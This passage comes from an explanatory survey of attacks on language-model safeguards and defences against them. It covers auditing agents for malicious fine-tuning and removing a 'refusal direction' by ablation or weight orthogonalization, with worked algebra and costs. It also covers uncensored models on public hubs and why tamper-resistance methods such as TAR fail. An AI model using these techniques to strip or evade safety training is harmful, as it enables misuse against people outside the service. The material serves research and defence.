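A provider can also leave the training unchanged and decide afterwards whether to release the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested how well a language model, acting as an auditor, could tell malicious fine-tuning jobs from honest ones. They gave the auditor the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The auditor could read examples, question both models, run a safety benchmark and write code, and it then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran it 20 times on each of 13 fine-tuned models, eight malicious and five harmless. They chose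 malicious datasets that ordinary content filters do not catch.

| What the auditor could use | Malicious jobs caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent caught about three times as many malicious jobs as the benchmark alone and caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. However, its detection rate with all tools at a 1% false alarm rate depends heavily on one audit. Only 100 of the audits with all tools were of harmless models, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm. If none are allowed, the detection rate falls to 6.2%.

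Even if the false-positive rate really were 1%, a large service would flag many honest customers. If ten of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would flag five or six of them along with about 100 honest ones, so roughly 95% of the flagged jobs would come from customers who had done nothing wrong. Some of these false alarms would still be useful. Egler and colleagues attribute some of the errors to benign training that had weakened the model's safety, which an honest customer would presumably want to know about.

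Tests with a fixed pass mark are also noisy. Suppose a provider runs 100 test requests in each of OpenAI's 13 categories and allows up to five failures per category (the numbers are invented). A model that fails 3% of the time in every category would still, by chance, exceed the limit in any given category about 8% of the time. If the categories are independent, it would fail at least one of the 13 about two thirds of the time. A provider can avoid this with a looser limit or more test requests, but a looser limit also lets through more unsafe models.

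Training also adds noise to safety measurements. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used 150 fine-tuned versions of two models to study whether these measurements can be repeated when only incidental details change, such as the random seed. In another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset that had once produced a passing GPT-4.1 mini model now produced a failing one with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this and advised the customer to try again in a day or two.

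### Watching how customers use the model

After release, the provider can monitor every request. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such monitoring for GPT-5, though not specifically for fine-tuned models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

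This could catch a customer whose altered model had passed every earlier check, because the customer still has to ask it for something harmful. It is also the least tested of these defences for fine-tuned models. Egler and colleagues leave it to future work, noting that they aimed to stop a malicious model before anyone could use it. Because the sanction applies to a whole organisation, an honest company with thousands of users can lose its service when a few of them keep asking dangerous questions. The provider also has to examine all the users' conversations to find those questions.

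### Which models customers can fine-tune in late 2026

OpenAI's wind-down of fine-tuning also affects existing customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 2 July 2026 organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the right to start new fine-tuning jobs. The company set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models used in the 2023 experiments. Until the service closes, established customers can train models of the GPT-4.1 generation. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its notice, so the closure is not evidence that the company considers the service impossible to secure.

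Microsoft still sells fine-tuning. In May 2026 its supported models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini, along with previews of several open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B. A Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. The newest supported model was GPT-5, which Microsoft moved in May from a private preview to general availability with gated access. OpenAI already recommends GPT-5.6 models as replacements for GPT-5 and has published a guide for moving to GPT-6. The models that customers can fine-tune through these two companies are therefore at least a generation old, and customers need approval for the best of them.

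GPT-5 is available only for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies tasks and a grader instead of example answers. The grader scores the answers that the model produces during training. Supplying a grader gives the customer more influence than supplying a file of examples, because the grader belongs to the part of the game that the Berkeley group left to the defender. The provider still runs the training and can inspect the grader, but screening the file only for harmful answers would be ineffective because the customer doesn't supply any answers.

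### A private copy

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes harmed everyone who relied on the shared filter. A fine-tuning job instead creates a separate model with its own name, and the provider's other customers keep using the original. If only the attacker uses the new model, it has no users who are harmed the way SpamBayes users were when they lost legitimate email.

The people most likely to be harmed are outside the service, such as the target of a fraud that the model helped to plan. The provider also has a stake, because its own computers produce the answers that breach its policies. Zhang and colleagues hold that providers bear direct responsibility for what their models produce. In 2023, Qi's team thought it unclear whether existing law would make anyone liable, and suggested that fine-tuning by another party might break the causal link to the model's creator. That argument seems weaker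 for a service than for downloaded weights, because the provider carries out the fine-tuning and runs the altered model itself.

Many customers fine-tune a model to build a product, so a customer's private copy may end up serving other people. Qi's team gives the example of a chatbot for high school students, who could receive harmful answers if the company behind it accidentally weakened the model's refusals. If an outsider secretly adds bad examples to the company's fine-tuning file, the company and the students are victims, as the users of SpamBayes were. This is a causative attack of the original kind, even though the provider may run the same training code for a customer who writes the bad examples on purpose.

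## Editing weights and activations without training

Someone who holds a model's weights can also change them by direct calculation, without minimising a loss or training the model to imitate example answers. The best-known method relies on a finding about how chat models represent refusal internally.

### A direction that controls refusal

As a language model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. A list of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, where $d$ is usually in the thousands. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. Researchers had already found directions that track properties of a text, such as its sentiment or language. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that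 controls refusal.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studies 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, the paper averages the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, and takes the difference between the two averages as the refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether the models needed this direction to refuse by removing it from their activations as they answered 100 harmful instructions. The original models had refused nearly all of them. Without the direction, they refused far fewer, and many of their answers were unsafe. The researchers then added the direction on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga might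 be dangerous. This second test helps rule out the possibility that removing the direction worked only by damaging something refusal needs, since damage would not explain why adding the direction produces refusals.

Results varied more between models on HarmBench, a harder set of 159 harmful requests. With each developer's default instructions in place, a permanent version of the edit led the three Qwen models tested to give harmful answers 78% to 84% of the time, compared with only 4.4% for the largest Llama 2 model. Without those instructions, which anyone running a downloaded model can leave out, the Llama 2 model's rate rose to 62.9%. The default instructions for Llama 2 ask for safe answers, whereas those for Qwen only ask the model to be helpful. Yet giving two Qwen models the Llama 2 instructions lowered their rates by just four to six percentage points. The Llama 2 models apparently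 could also refuse by following an instruction to be safe, and the edit left much of that ability intact.

The edit mostly preserved general ability. On standard tests other than TruthfulQA, the average drop was below one percentage point, and Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU. Qwen 7B was an exception, falling from 48.1% to 41.8% on school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version suggested reasons for a cover-up. Some TruthfulQA questions are close to topics that models refuse, so the edit may have removed a little useful scepticism along with the refusals.

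The computing cost was under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. Lermen and colleagues had spent up to $200 fine-tuning a model of that size.

### The algebra of ablation and orthogonalization

Let $h$ be an activation and $r$ the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The product $r^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $r$. Ablation subtracts that much of $r$ from $h$:

$$h' = h - r\,(r^\top h)$$

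Take an activation of only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and let $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$r^\top h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$$

$$h' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The new activation has no component along $r$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times (-0.6) = 0$. The part of $h$ perpendicular to $r$ is unchanged. Ablation removes one of two dimensions in this example but one of thousands in a real model, which helps explain why most abilities survive.

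Ablation changes activations, so the person running the model has to repeat it for every token and at every layer. Orthogonalization makes the change permanent by applying the same projection to every table of weights $W$ whose output goes into the running list:

$$W' = W - r\,r^\top W$$

The two operations give the same result. Suppose the running list is $x$ before a layer adds its output $Wt$, where $t$ is what the layer has computed so far. Ablating the sum gives

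$$(x + Wt) - r\,r^\top (x + Wt) = (x - r\,r^\top x) + (W - r\,r^\top W)\,t$$

If $x$ has no component along $r$, the first bracket is $x$ and the whole expression equals $x + W't$, which is what the edited table would have produced. With an edited first table, the list starts with no component along $r$, and later additions don't introduce one. Each layer therefore receives the same numbers in both versions and computes the same $t$.

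In the toy case, suppose $(2, 1)$ is the sum of two contributions, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Projecting them separately gives $(0.64, -0.48)$ and $(0.16, -0.12)$, which add up to $(0.8, -0.6)$, the same result as before.

Orthogonalization also has the form of a very small LoRA adapter. The correction $-r\,r^\top W$ is a single column, $-r$, multiplied by a single row, $r^\top W$. These are $B$ and $A$ in LoRA's notation, and for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix they hold 2,000 numbers in total. LoRA training finds $B$ and $A$ by lowering a loss over example answers, whereas orthogonalization computes them directly from $r$ and $W$.

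### What later research has qualified

Refusal has more structure than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ span such a cone, any mixture $\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2$ also controls refusal, as long as neither coefficient is negative and at least one is positive. The researchers also found several directions that work independently, so that removing one does not change how the model uses another. Directions at right angles are not necessarily independent in this sense, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along another.

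The simple edit can still work despite these other directions, because removing any one direction in a cone can be enough to make the model answer. Removing several closely related directions at once can suppress refusals more effectively, as Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) found in *SOM Directions are Better than One*.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for example when a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees). Even so, adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it worded the refusals. Removing the safety direction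 was more selective, because safety refusals fell sharply but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

It's also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes later experiments by Zhao and colleagues that separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. A model can apparently represent a request as harmful while answering it. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model still computed much of what it needed for a refusal.

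The edit works better on some models than on others. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, applied the same version to 24 models with between 600 million and a trillion weights. Some stopped refusing requests in every category of harm, while Mistral Large and GLM 4.7 hardly changed. A model's architecture and type of safety training partly predicted the outcome, but its size did not. No model's MMLU score fell by more than 2.8 points. The models that resisted this uniform edit might still be vulnerable to one tailored to them.

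MMLU can also miss changes in a model's behavior. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave two models and their edited versions the same reports on 60 Polish companies and asked whether each share price would rise or fall in the coming week. The original models never refused this task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Yet the edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. None of the models could predict the market, so the edit changed their disposition, not their skill. One producer made both edited models, so the side effects may come from the general method or from that producer's version of it.

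These studies weaken the claim that a single direction explains refusal. They do not contradict the practical finding that, in many chat models, removing one direction stops most safety refusals with little loss of general ability.

### Neither a causative nor an exploratory attack

Direct editing differs from both kinds of attack in the Berkeley group's game:

| | Training data | Learning step | Model | Later requests |
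|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causative attack | Attacker influences some or all of it | Defender runs it | Changes through learning | May be ordinary |
| Exploratory attack | Attacker leaves it alone | Attacker leaves it alone | Stays the same | Attacker crafts them |
| Direct edit | None | None | Attacker changes it | May be ordinary |

An edit that uses no training data or learning step cannot be a causative attack. It isn't exploratory either, because it changes the model and lets the attacker use plainly worded requests.

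The argument's weak point is that somebody first has to find $r$. Arditi and colleagues did so by running the models on 256 example instructions, and one could regard those runs as the probing that exploratory attackers do. But an exploratory attacker uses what the probes reveal to write a better input for the defender's system, whereas Arditi and colleagues used theirs to produce a different model. Their runs also depended on reading activations, which a spammer sending messages to a filter never sees.

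There is no sharp line between calculating an edit and training one. The 256 instructions could also be called training data, since averaging is a simple form of learning. The average of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. Wollschläger and colleagues come closer to ordinary training. They keep the model's weights fixed but find the direction by gradient descent, with a loss that includes target answers to harmful requests.

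Even so, the defender's learner never processes these examples. The attacker chooses the examples and the calculation, then applies the result, whereas a causative attack, by definition, requires influence over data from which the defender's system learns. The person making the edit doesn't need examples either, because someone who received $r$ from another researcher could orthogonalize the weights without running the model. The objection therefore applies only when $r$ is computed from examples, and a classification that relied on it would treat two identical edited files differently depending on where their makers got $r$.

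*Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026), by Piras, Mura and colleagues, instead describes removing the refusal direction as an evasion attack, the usual modern name for an exploratory attack that gets a harmful input accepted. This argument comes from within adversarial machine learning, as co-author Battista Biggio was also the first author of *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. The researchers imagine a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the activations of refused prompts from those of answered ones. Ablating the refusal direction moves a harmful prompt's activation onto the boundary between the two groups, much as a spammer changes a message just enough to get it past a filter. This view led them to a stronger method that moves the activation well past the boundary.

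The comparison is mathematically useful, but it treats activations as inputs. A spammer can alter a message because it comes from outside the system, whereas activations arise inside the model and can be altered only by someone who controls the computation. The probe is also not part of the defender's system, since researchers build it to describe what the model does. Finally, orthogonalization permanently changes the model and has the same effect as ablation. Calling ablation exploratory would therefore mean either calling orthogonalization exploratory too, contrary to the definition, or classifying two equivalent interventions differently.

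Arditi and colleagues also studied an attack that really is exploratory. Adding a string of apparently meaningless text to harmful requests strongly suppressed the refusal direction inside Qwen 1.8B. The string and the edit can therefore have similar internal effects, although the edit requires the weights and the string requires only the ability to send text. They analysed just one string and one model, but the example shows why the classification of these attacks depends on whether a taxonomy sorts them by their effects or by the attacker's powers.

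### Safeguards that only expect fine-tuning

The distinction between editing and training also matters because a defence against one may do little against the other. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two safeguards that developers can train into a model before releasing it. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model's refusals will survive them, and SEAM is meant to ensure that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general ability. Neither is designed to stop an attacker who doesn't use fine-tuning.

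Kuo and colleagues removed refusal directions from Llama 3.1 8B with and without these safeguards. The table gives the share of harmful requests from three test sets that received a harmful answer, before and after the edit:

| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

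SEAM gave little protection. TAR seems to have done better, but its figures are less reliable. Elsewhere, the paper reports TAR's results after the edit as 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. In a separate comparison that used another judge and held-out BeaverTails questions, the edited TAR model gave harmful answers 83% of the time instead of 26%. TAR had also removed much of the model's ability before any attack, lowering its MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. TamperBench found a similar loss in another model trained with TAR.

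For the results in the table, Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version produced a harmful reply. When they instead chose one version in advance, using separate questions, the SEAM model gave harmful answers to 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench requests, but only 8% of the HarmBench requests. With ten versions, the figures were 70%, 96% and 93%. Someone with a private copy of the model can make that many attempts, but would still have to recognise which reply was useful.

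A single edit changed the MMLU score by no more than 1.5 points in any of the three models, so they kept most of their general ability. Kuo and colleagues attribute the defenses' failures to the dangerous knowledge that remains in the weights. TAR and SEAM control what happens when someone follows gradients away from the released weights, but projection moves the weights directly to a point those gradients may not lead to. When the researchers included the edit in a model's safety training, the rate of harmful answers after the edit fell only from 99% to 65%.

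### Pruning and control over the opening words

Pruning sets selected weights to zero or removes whole parts of a network, usually to make a model smaller and faster. Arditi and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues showing that removing a small set of safety-critical parts can weaken refusals while preserving other abilities. Doing this deliberately requires no training, although it may require example inputs to decide what to remove. A developer who prunes a model only to save memory could conceivably weaken its refusals too, in which case there would be no attacker to classify, as with accidental harm from fine-tuning.

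Prefilling is another border case because it doesn't change the model at all. Someone running a downloaded model writes the first words of its answer and lets it continue from there. This exploits the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues described. Kuo and colleagues found that one fixed, agreeable opening raised the rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails only from 13% to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B. For a small Qwen model with SEAM, prefilling raised the rate from 1% to 34%, while editing raised it to 16%.

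Prefilling fits the exploratory class fairly well, because the attacker supplies text and does not edit the weights or activations. Unlike a spammer, who writes only the message that a filter classifies, the attacker also writes part of the model's output. The model then continues from that text as if it had generated it. A provider can prevent this by not letting users write the start of an answer, but a developer who has released the weights has no control over what users put there.

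### Edited models on public hubs

Orthogonalization produces an ordinary model file that other people can download and run. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted such files on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety training, plus 8,164 repackaged copies. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, most of which are compressed to fit on home computers.

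These totals cover fine-tuned models as well as directly edited ones, and 21% of the originals had no information about the method. But much of the recent growth came from editing. In November 2025 a free tool reduced editing to a single command, and by early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. New originals rose from an average of about 89 a month before its release to about 338 a month afterwards. The number of people or groups making such models grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

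10a Labs found the files through keyword searches and had a language model classify them, without checking its accuracy against human judgement. 10a Labs also counted repositories, which may contain duplicate weights, and did not search other hubs. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The uncensored models averaged over 15,000 downloads each. The two counts do not give a growth rate, because the studies used different methods and covered different periods, but both studies found thousands of these models.

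Taking down an original model has limited effect once other people have copied it. 10a Labs reports that one account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, but copies remained in circulation. It also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest, including many general chatbots, as ambiguous.

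Many people therefore use edited models without having edited one. They can download a finished model and ask it a question without finding a refusal direction, altering weights or writing a deceptive prompt.

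## Making released weights resist modification

A developer cannot control what people do to a model's weights after publishing them, but it can choose which weights to publish. Several research groups have looked for weights that work well for ordinary purposes but are hard to adapt for harmful ones, even for someone who can train or edit them freely.

### The old game in reverse

In the Berkeley group's game, the defender chose the learning algorithm and the attacker supplied some of the data. With released weights, the roles change places:

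1. The developer trains a model and publishes its weights, $\theta_G$.
2. The attacker studies the weights and chooses a procedure $A$, which may be a training run, a direct edit or several of these in a row. Its cost $c(A)$ has to fit the attacker's budget.
3. The procedure produces new weights, $A(\theta_G)$.
4. The attacker succeeds if the new model gives harmful answers and has kept enough ability for those answers to be useful.

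After releasing the weights, the developer can influence the attacker's training only through those starting weights, much as a spammer could influence a filter only through the training mail. The roles are reversed here, since the defender is trying to make the attacker's learner fail.

Tamper resistance is the cost of the cheapest procedure that succeeds:

$$R(\theta_G) = \min_A \{\, c(A) : \text{harm}(A(\theta_G)) \ge s,\ \ \text{ability}(A(\theta_G)) \ge u \,\}$$

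The thresholds $s$ and $u$ set how harmful and how capable the altered model must be. A developer could make $R$ very high by publishing useless weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting a model with noise would do this, so a test of any defence must also measure what the model can do before an attack.

An attacker with enough money can pay $R$, however high it is. $R$ cannot exceed the cost of training an equally capable model from scratch, because an attacker can do that instead of modifying the released weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make undoing them onerous.

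Only one attacker has to pay to modify a model, because others can download the altered version. Lermen and colleagues removed a large model's refusals for under $200. If 15,000 people downloaded a model altered at that price, the cost would be about 1.3 cents per person. Even a million-dollar attack would cost about $67 per person.

Measuring $R$ is also harder than defining it. A successful attack shows that $R$ is no higher than what that attack required, but a failed attack doesn't rule out less demanding ones that nobody tried. The 2006 bound on moving a detector was a proven minimum, because the defender's retraining rule limited every possible attack. Experiments on language models provide no such minimum. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests learning from the makers of safes. A TL-15 safe is rated to withstand an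 expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

### Training against simulated attackers

The best-known defence of this kind is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues used it mainly to keep Llama 3 8B from answering questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They first applied an ordinary safeguard that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random directions. An attacker can easily undo that safeguard alone, so TAR then trains the model further, repeating these steps 750 times:

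1. Make copies of the current weights and fine-tune them for 64 steps, as various attackers might. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how much hazardous text the attacked copies can now predict.
3. Calculate which change to the weights would make the attacked copies worse at this, and apply that change to the original weights. This is the outer loop.
4. In the same update, correct any loss of ability on harmless text.

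The outer loop is looking for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average result of the simulated attacks, the second protects ability, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between them.

Calculating the change in step 3 exactly would require tracing how each of the 64 attack steps depends on the starting weights. TAR approximates it by writing the attacked weights as $\theta + \Delta$ and treating $\Delta$, the change made by the attack, as fixed. It can then use the gradient at the attacked weights as the gradient with respect to the original weights. This ignores how different starting weights would change $\Delta$.

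The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to matter a great deal. An obvious choice is to make the attacker's own loss as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

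$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With four possible tokens, entropy is highest, at about 1.39, when each has a probability of 25% and the model is guessing. Unlike the attacker's loss, entropy has a maximum, so training cannot increase it indefinitely. When training used entropy instead of the attacker's loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step, not only at the start.

The term that preserves ability has two parts:

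$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is harmless text and $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting it. The second term is the squared distance between the model's activations on that text, $h_\theta(x)$, and those of a reference copy from before this stage of training, $h_{\theta_0}(x)$. It penalises the model for processing harmless text differently, even if its predictions are still good.

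Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished biology model in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table compares its scores with those of models treated with two earlier methods for removing knowledge, LLMU and RMU, on a test where guessing would score 25%.

| Defence | General knowledge before attack | Hazardous biology before attack | Hazardous biology after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
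| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

All three methods hid the knowledge, but on these averages only TAR kept most of it hidden. The results for chemical and cyber knowledge were similar. TAR also reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects. It helped much less when the researchers used it to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

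### Repeating the attacks

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and 28 attacks. A later version changed these figures to hundreds of steps and 26 attacks. Qi, who also led the study of opening tokens, worked with colleagues to test the original claims on models the TAR team had released. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which TAR was meant to withstand.

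They first reran three of the original attacks with the original code, five times each, changing the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a training run. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on hazardous biology to about 45%. In the new runs, the best attempt at each of the three exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so the same attack could do much better in one run than in another, and an attacker can run it five times and keep the best model.

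Averaging the results across attacks had hidden another weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that fine-tuning with LoRA largely defeats TAR, but only two of their 28 attacks used LoRA. To take invented numbers, if 26 attacks left accuracy at 27% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be under 30%. The defense would look successful, even though an attacker using either of those two attacks would recover nearly all the knowledge.

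Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless biology text that the defence was designed to leave alone, and its accuracy on hazardous questions largely recovered. The text did not contain the hazardous facts, so the model must have already had them. Even without fine-tuning, an earlier version of the model scored above 45% when the researchers put the questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers, compared with near 25% in the standard test format. The newer version no longer had this flaw but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

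The researchers found that gradients were enormous in the first steps of fine-tuning a model protected with TAR. This probably caused updates so large that they broke the model, which would explain why TAR had defeated some attacks. Attacks that kept the early updates small avoided this and reliably recovered the knowledge, so TAR had apparently disrupted only the start of fine-tuning.

A different test shows how easily such damage can be mistaken for safety. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned eleven models on hazardous material. Every 100 steps, they multiplied each model's safety score, the share of hazardous biology questions it got wrong, by its average score on general tests. The TAR model's safety score averaged 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Since guessing would give 25%, it must often have failed to give a usable answer.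 Its general score averaged 0.144, and it came last overall.

That ranking slightly understates TAR's value as a defence against deliberate attack. If fine-tuning ruins the model, the attacker has failed, as the developer intended. But this also harms honest users who want to fine-tune the model for something else, and everyone is worse off if the model was already worse before the attack, as TamperBench also found for a model trained with TAR.

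Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best resistance that outside testers have found is several hundred training steps. The different units exaggerate the gap, because each step usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 in a batch, 10,000 examples take only 313 steps. But TAR's original claim was 5,000 steps, and the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated took 1,000.

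### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the pretraining data is a different way to raise $R$. If the dangerous knowledge is never in the weights, the attacker has to supply it. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added later. The experiment was well designed to find out why, because all the models had the same architecture and trained on 550 billion tokens, with or without filtering.

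To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The strict filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a milder version kept flagged documents that a small classifier judged harmless and removed only 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

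O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct the WMDP-Bio test, because always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so a model can look knowledgeable without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second version and showed no loss on unrelated tests.

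Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring back any hazardous knowledge, which is good evidence that the models lacked it. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful material. TAR also failed this kind of test.

How much of their resistance comes from that lack is less certain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the speed of retraining also depends on how the weights happen to express what the model computes. Take a model whose output depends only on the product of two weights, $ab$. It behaves identically with $a = b = 1$ and with $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the product by about

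$$-\eta g\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

This is $-2\eta g$ in the first case and about $-100\eta g$ in the second, so two models with the same behaviour can learn at very different speeds. By rearranging some weights without changing the model's outputs, the researchers made O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model slower to retrain than a filtered one. The number of training steps therefore reflects more than missing knowledge. An attacker who understood such a rearrangement might be able to reverse it with little effort, but an attacker retraining a filtered model would still have to find the missing facts elsewhere.

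Other experiments suggest that developers can take pretraining data filtering further. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and periodically trained the model to become worse at predicting such text. A billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models.

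Broad filters also throw away good material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents and proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

### The contrary result for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, was less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused GPT-4o's filter for dangerous material and roughly halved several sets of biology data. To test the effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

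This is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the subject, even if that meant losing many harmless ones, whereas OpenAI left about half of the affected biology data in place. Because documents often repeat the same facts, a model trained on the remaining half may still learn most of them. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways. But O'Brien and colleagues used small models that were not competitive with others of their size, so their success may not carry over to a model like gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering probably matter, and complain that developers seldom disclose how much they removed.

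### Knowledge and willingness

Even a perfect filter for dangerous facts would leave a model willing to help with anything else. Researchers have also tried filtering out toxic and generally harmful text, but O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one such project and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. In two earlier projects, filtering sometimes made models easier to trick with prompts.

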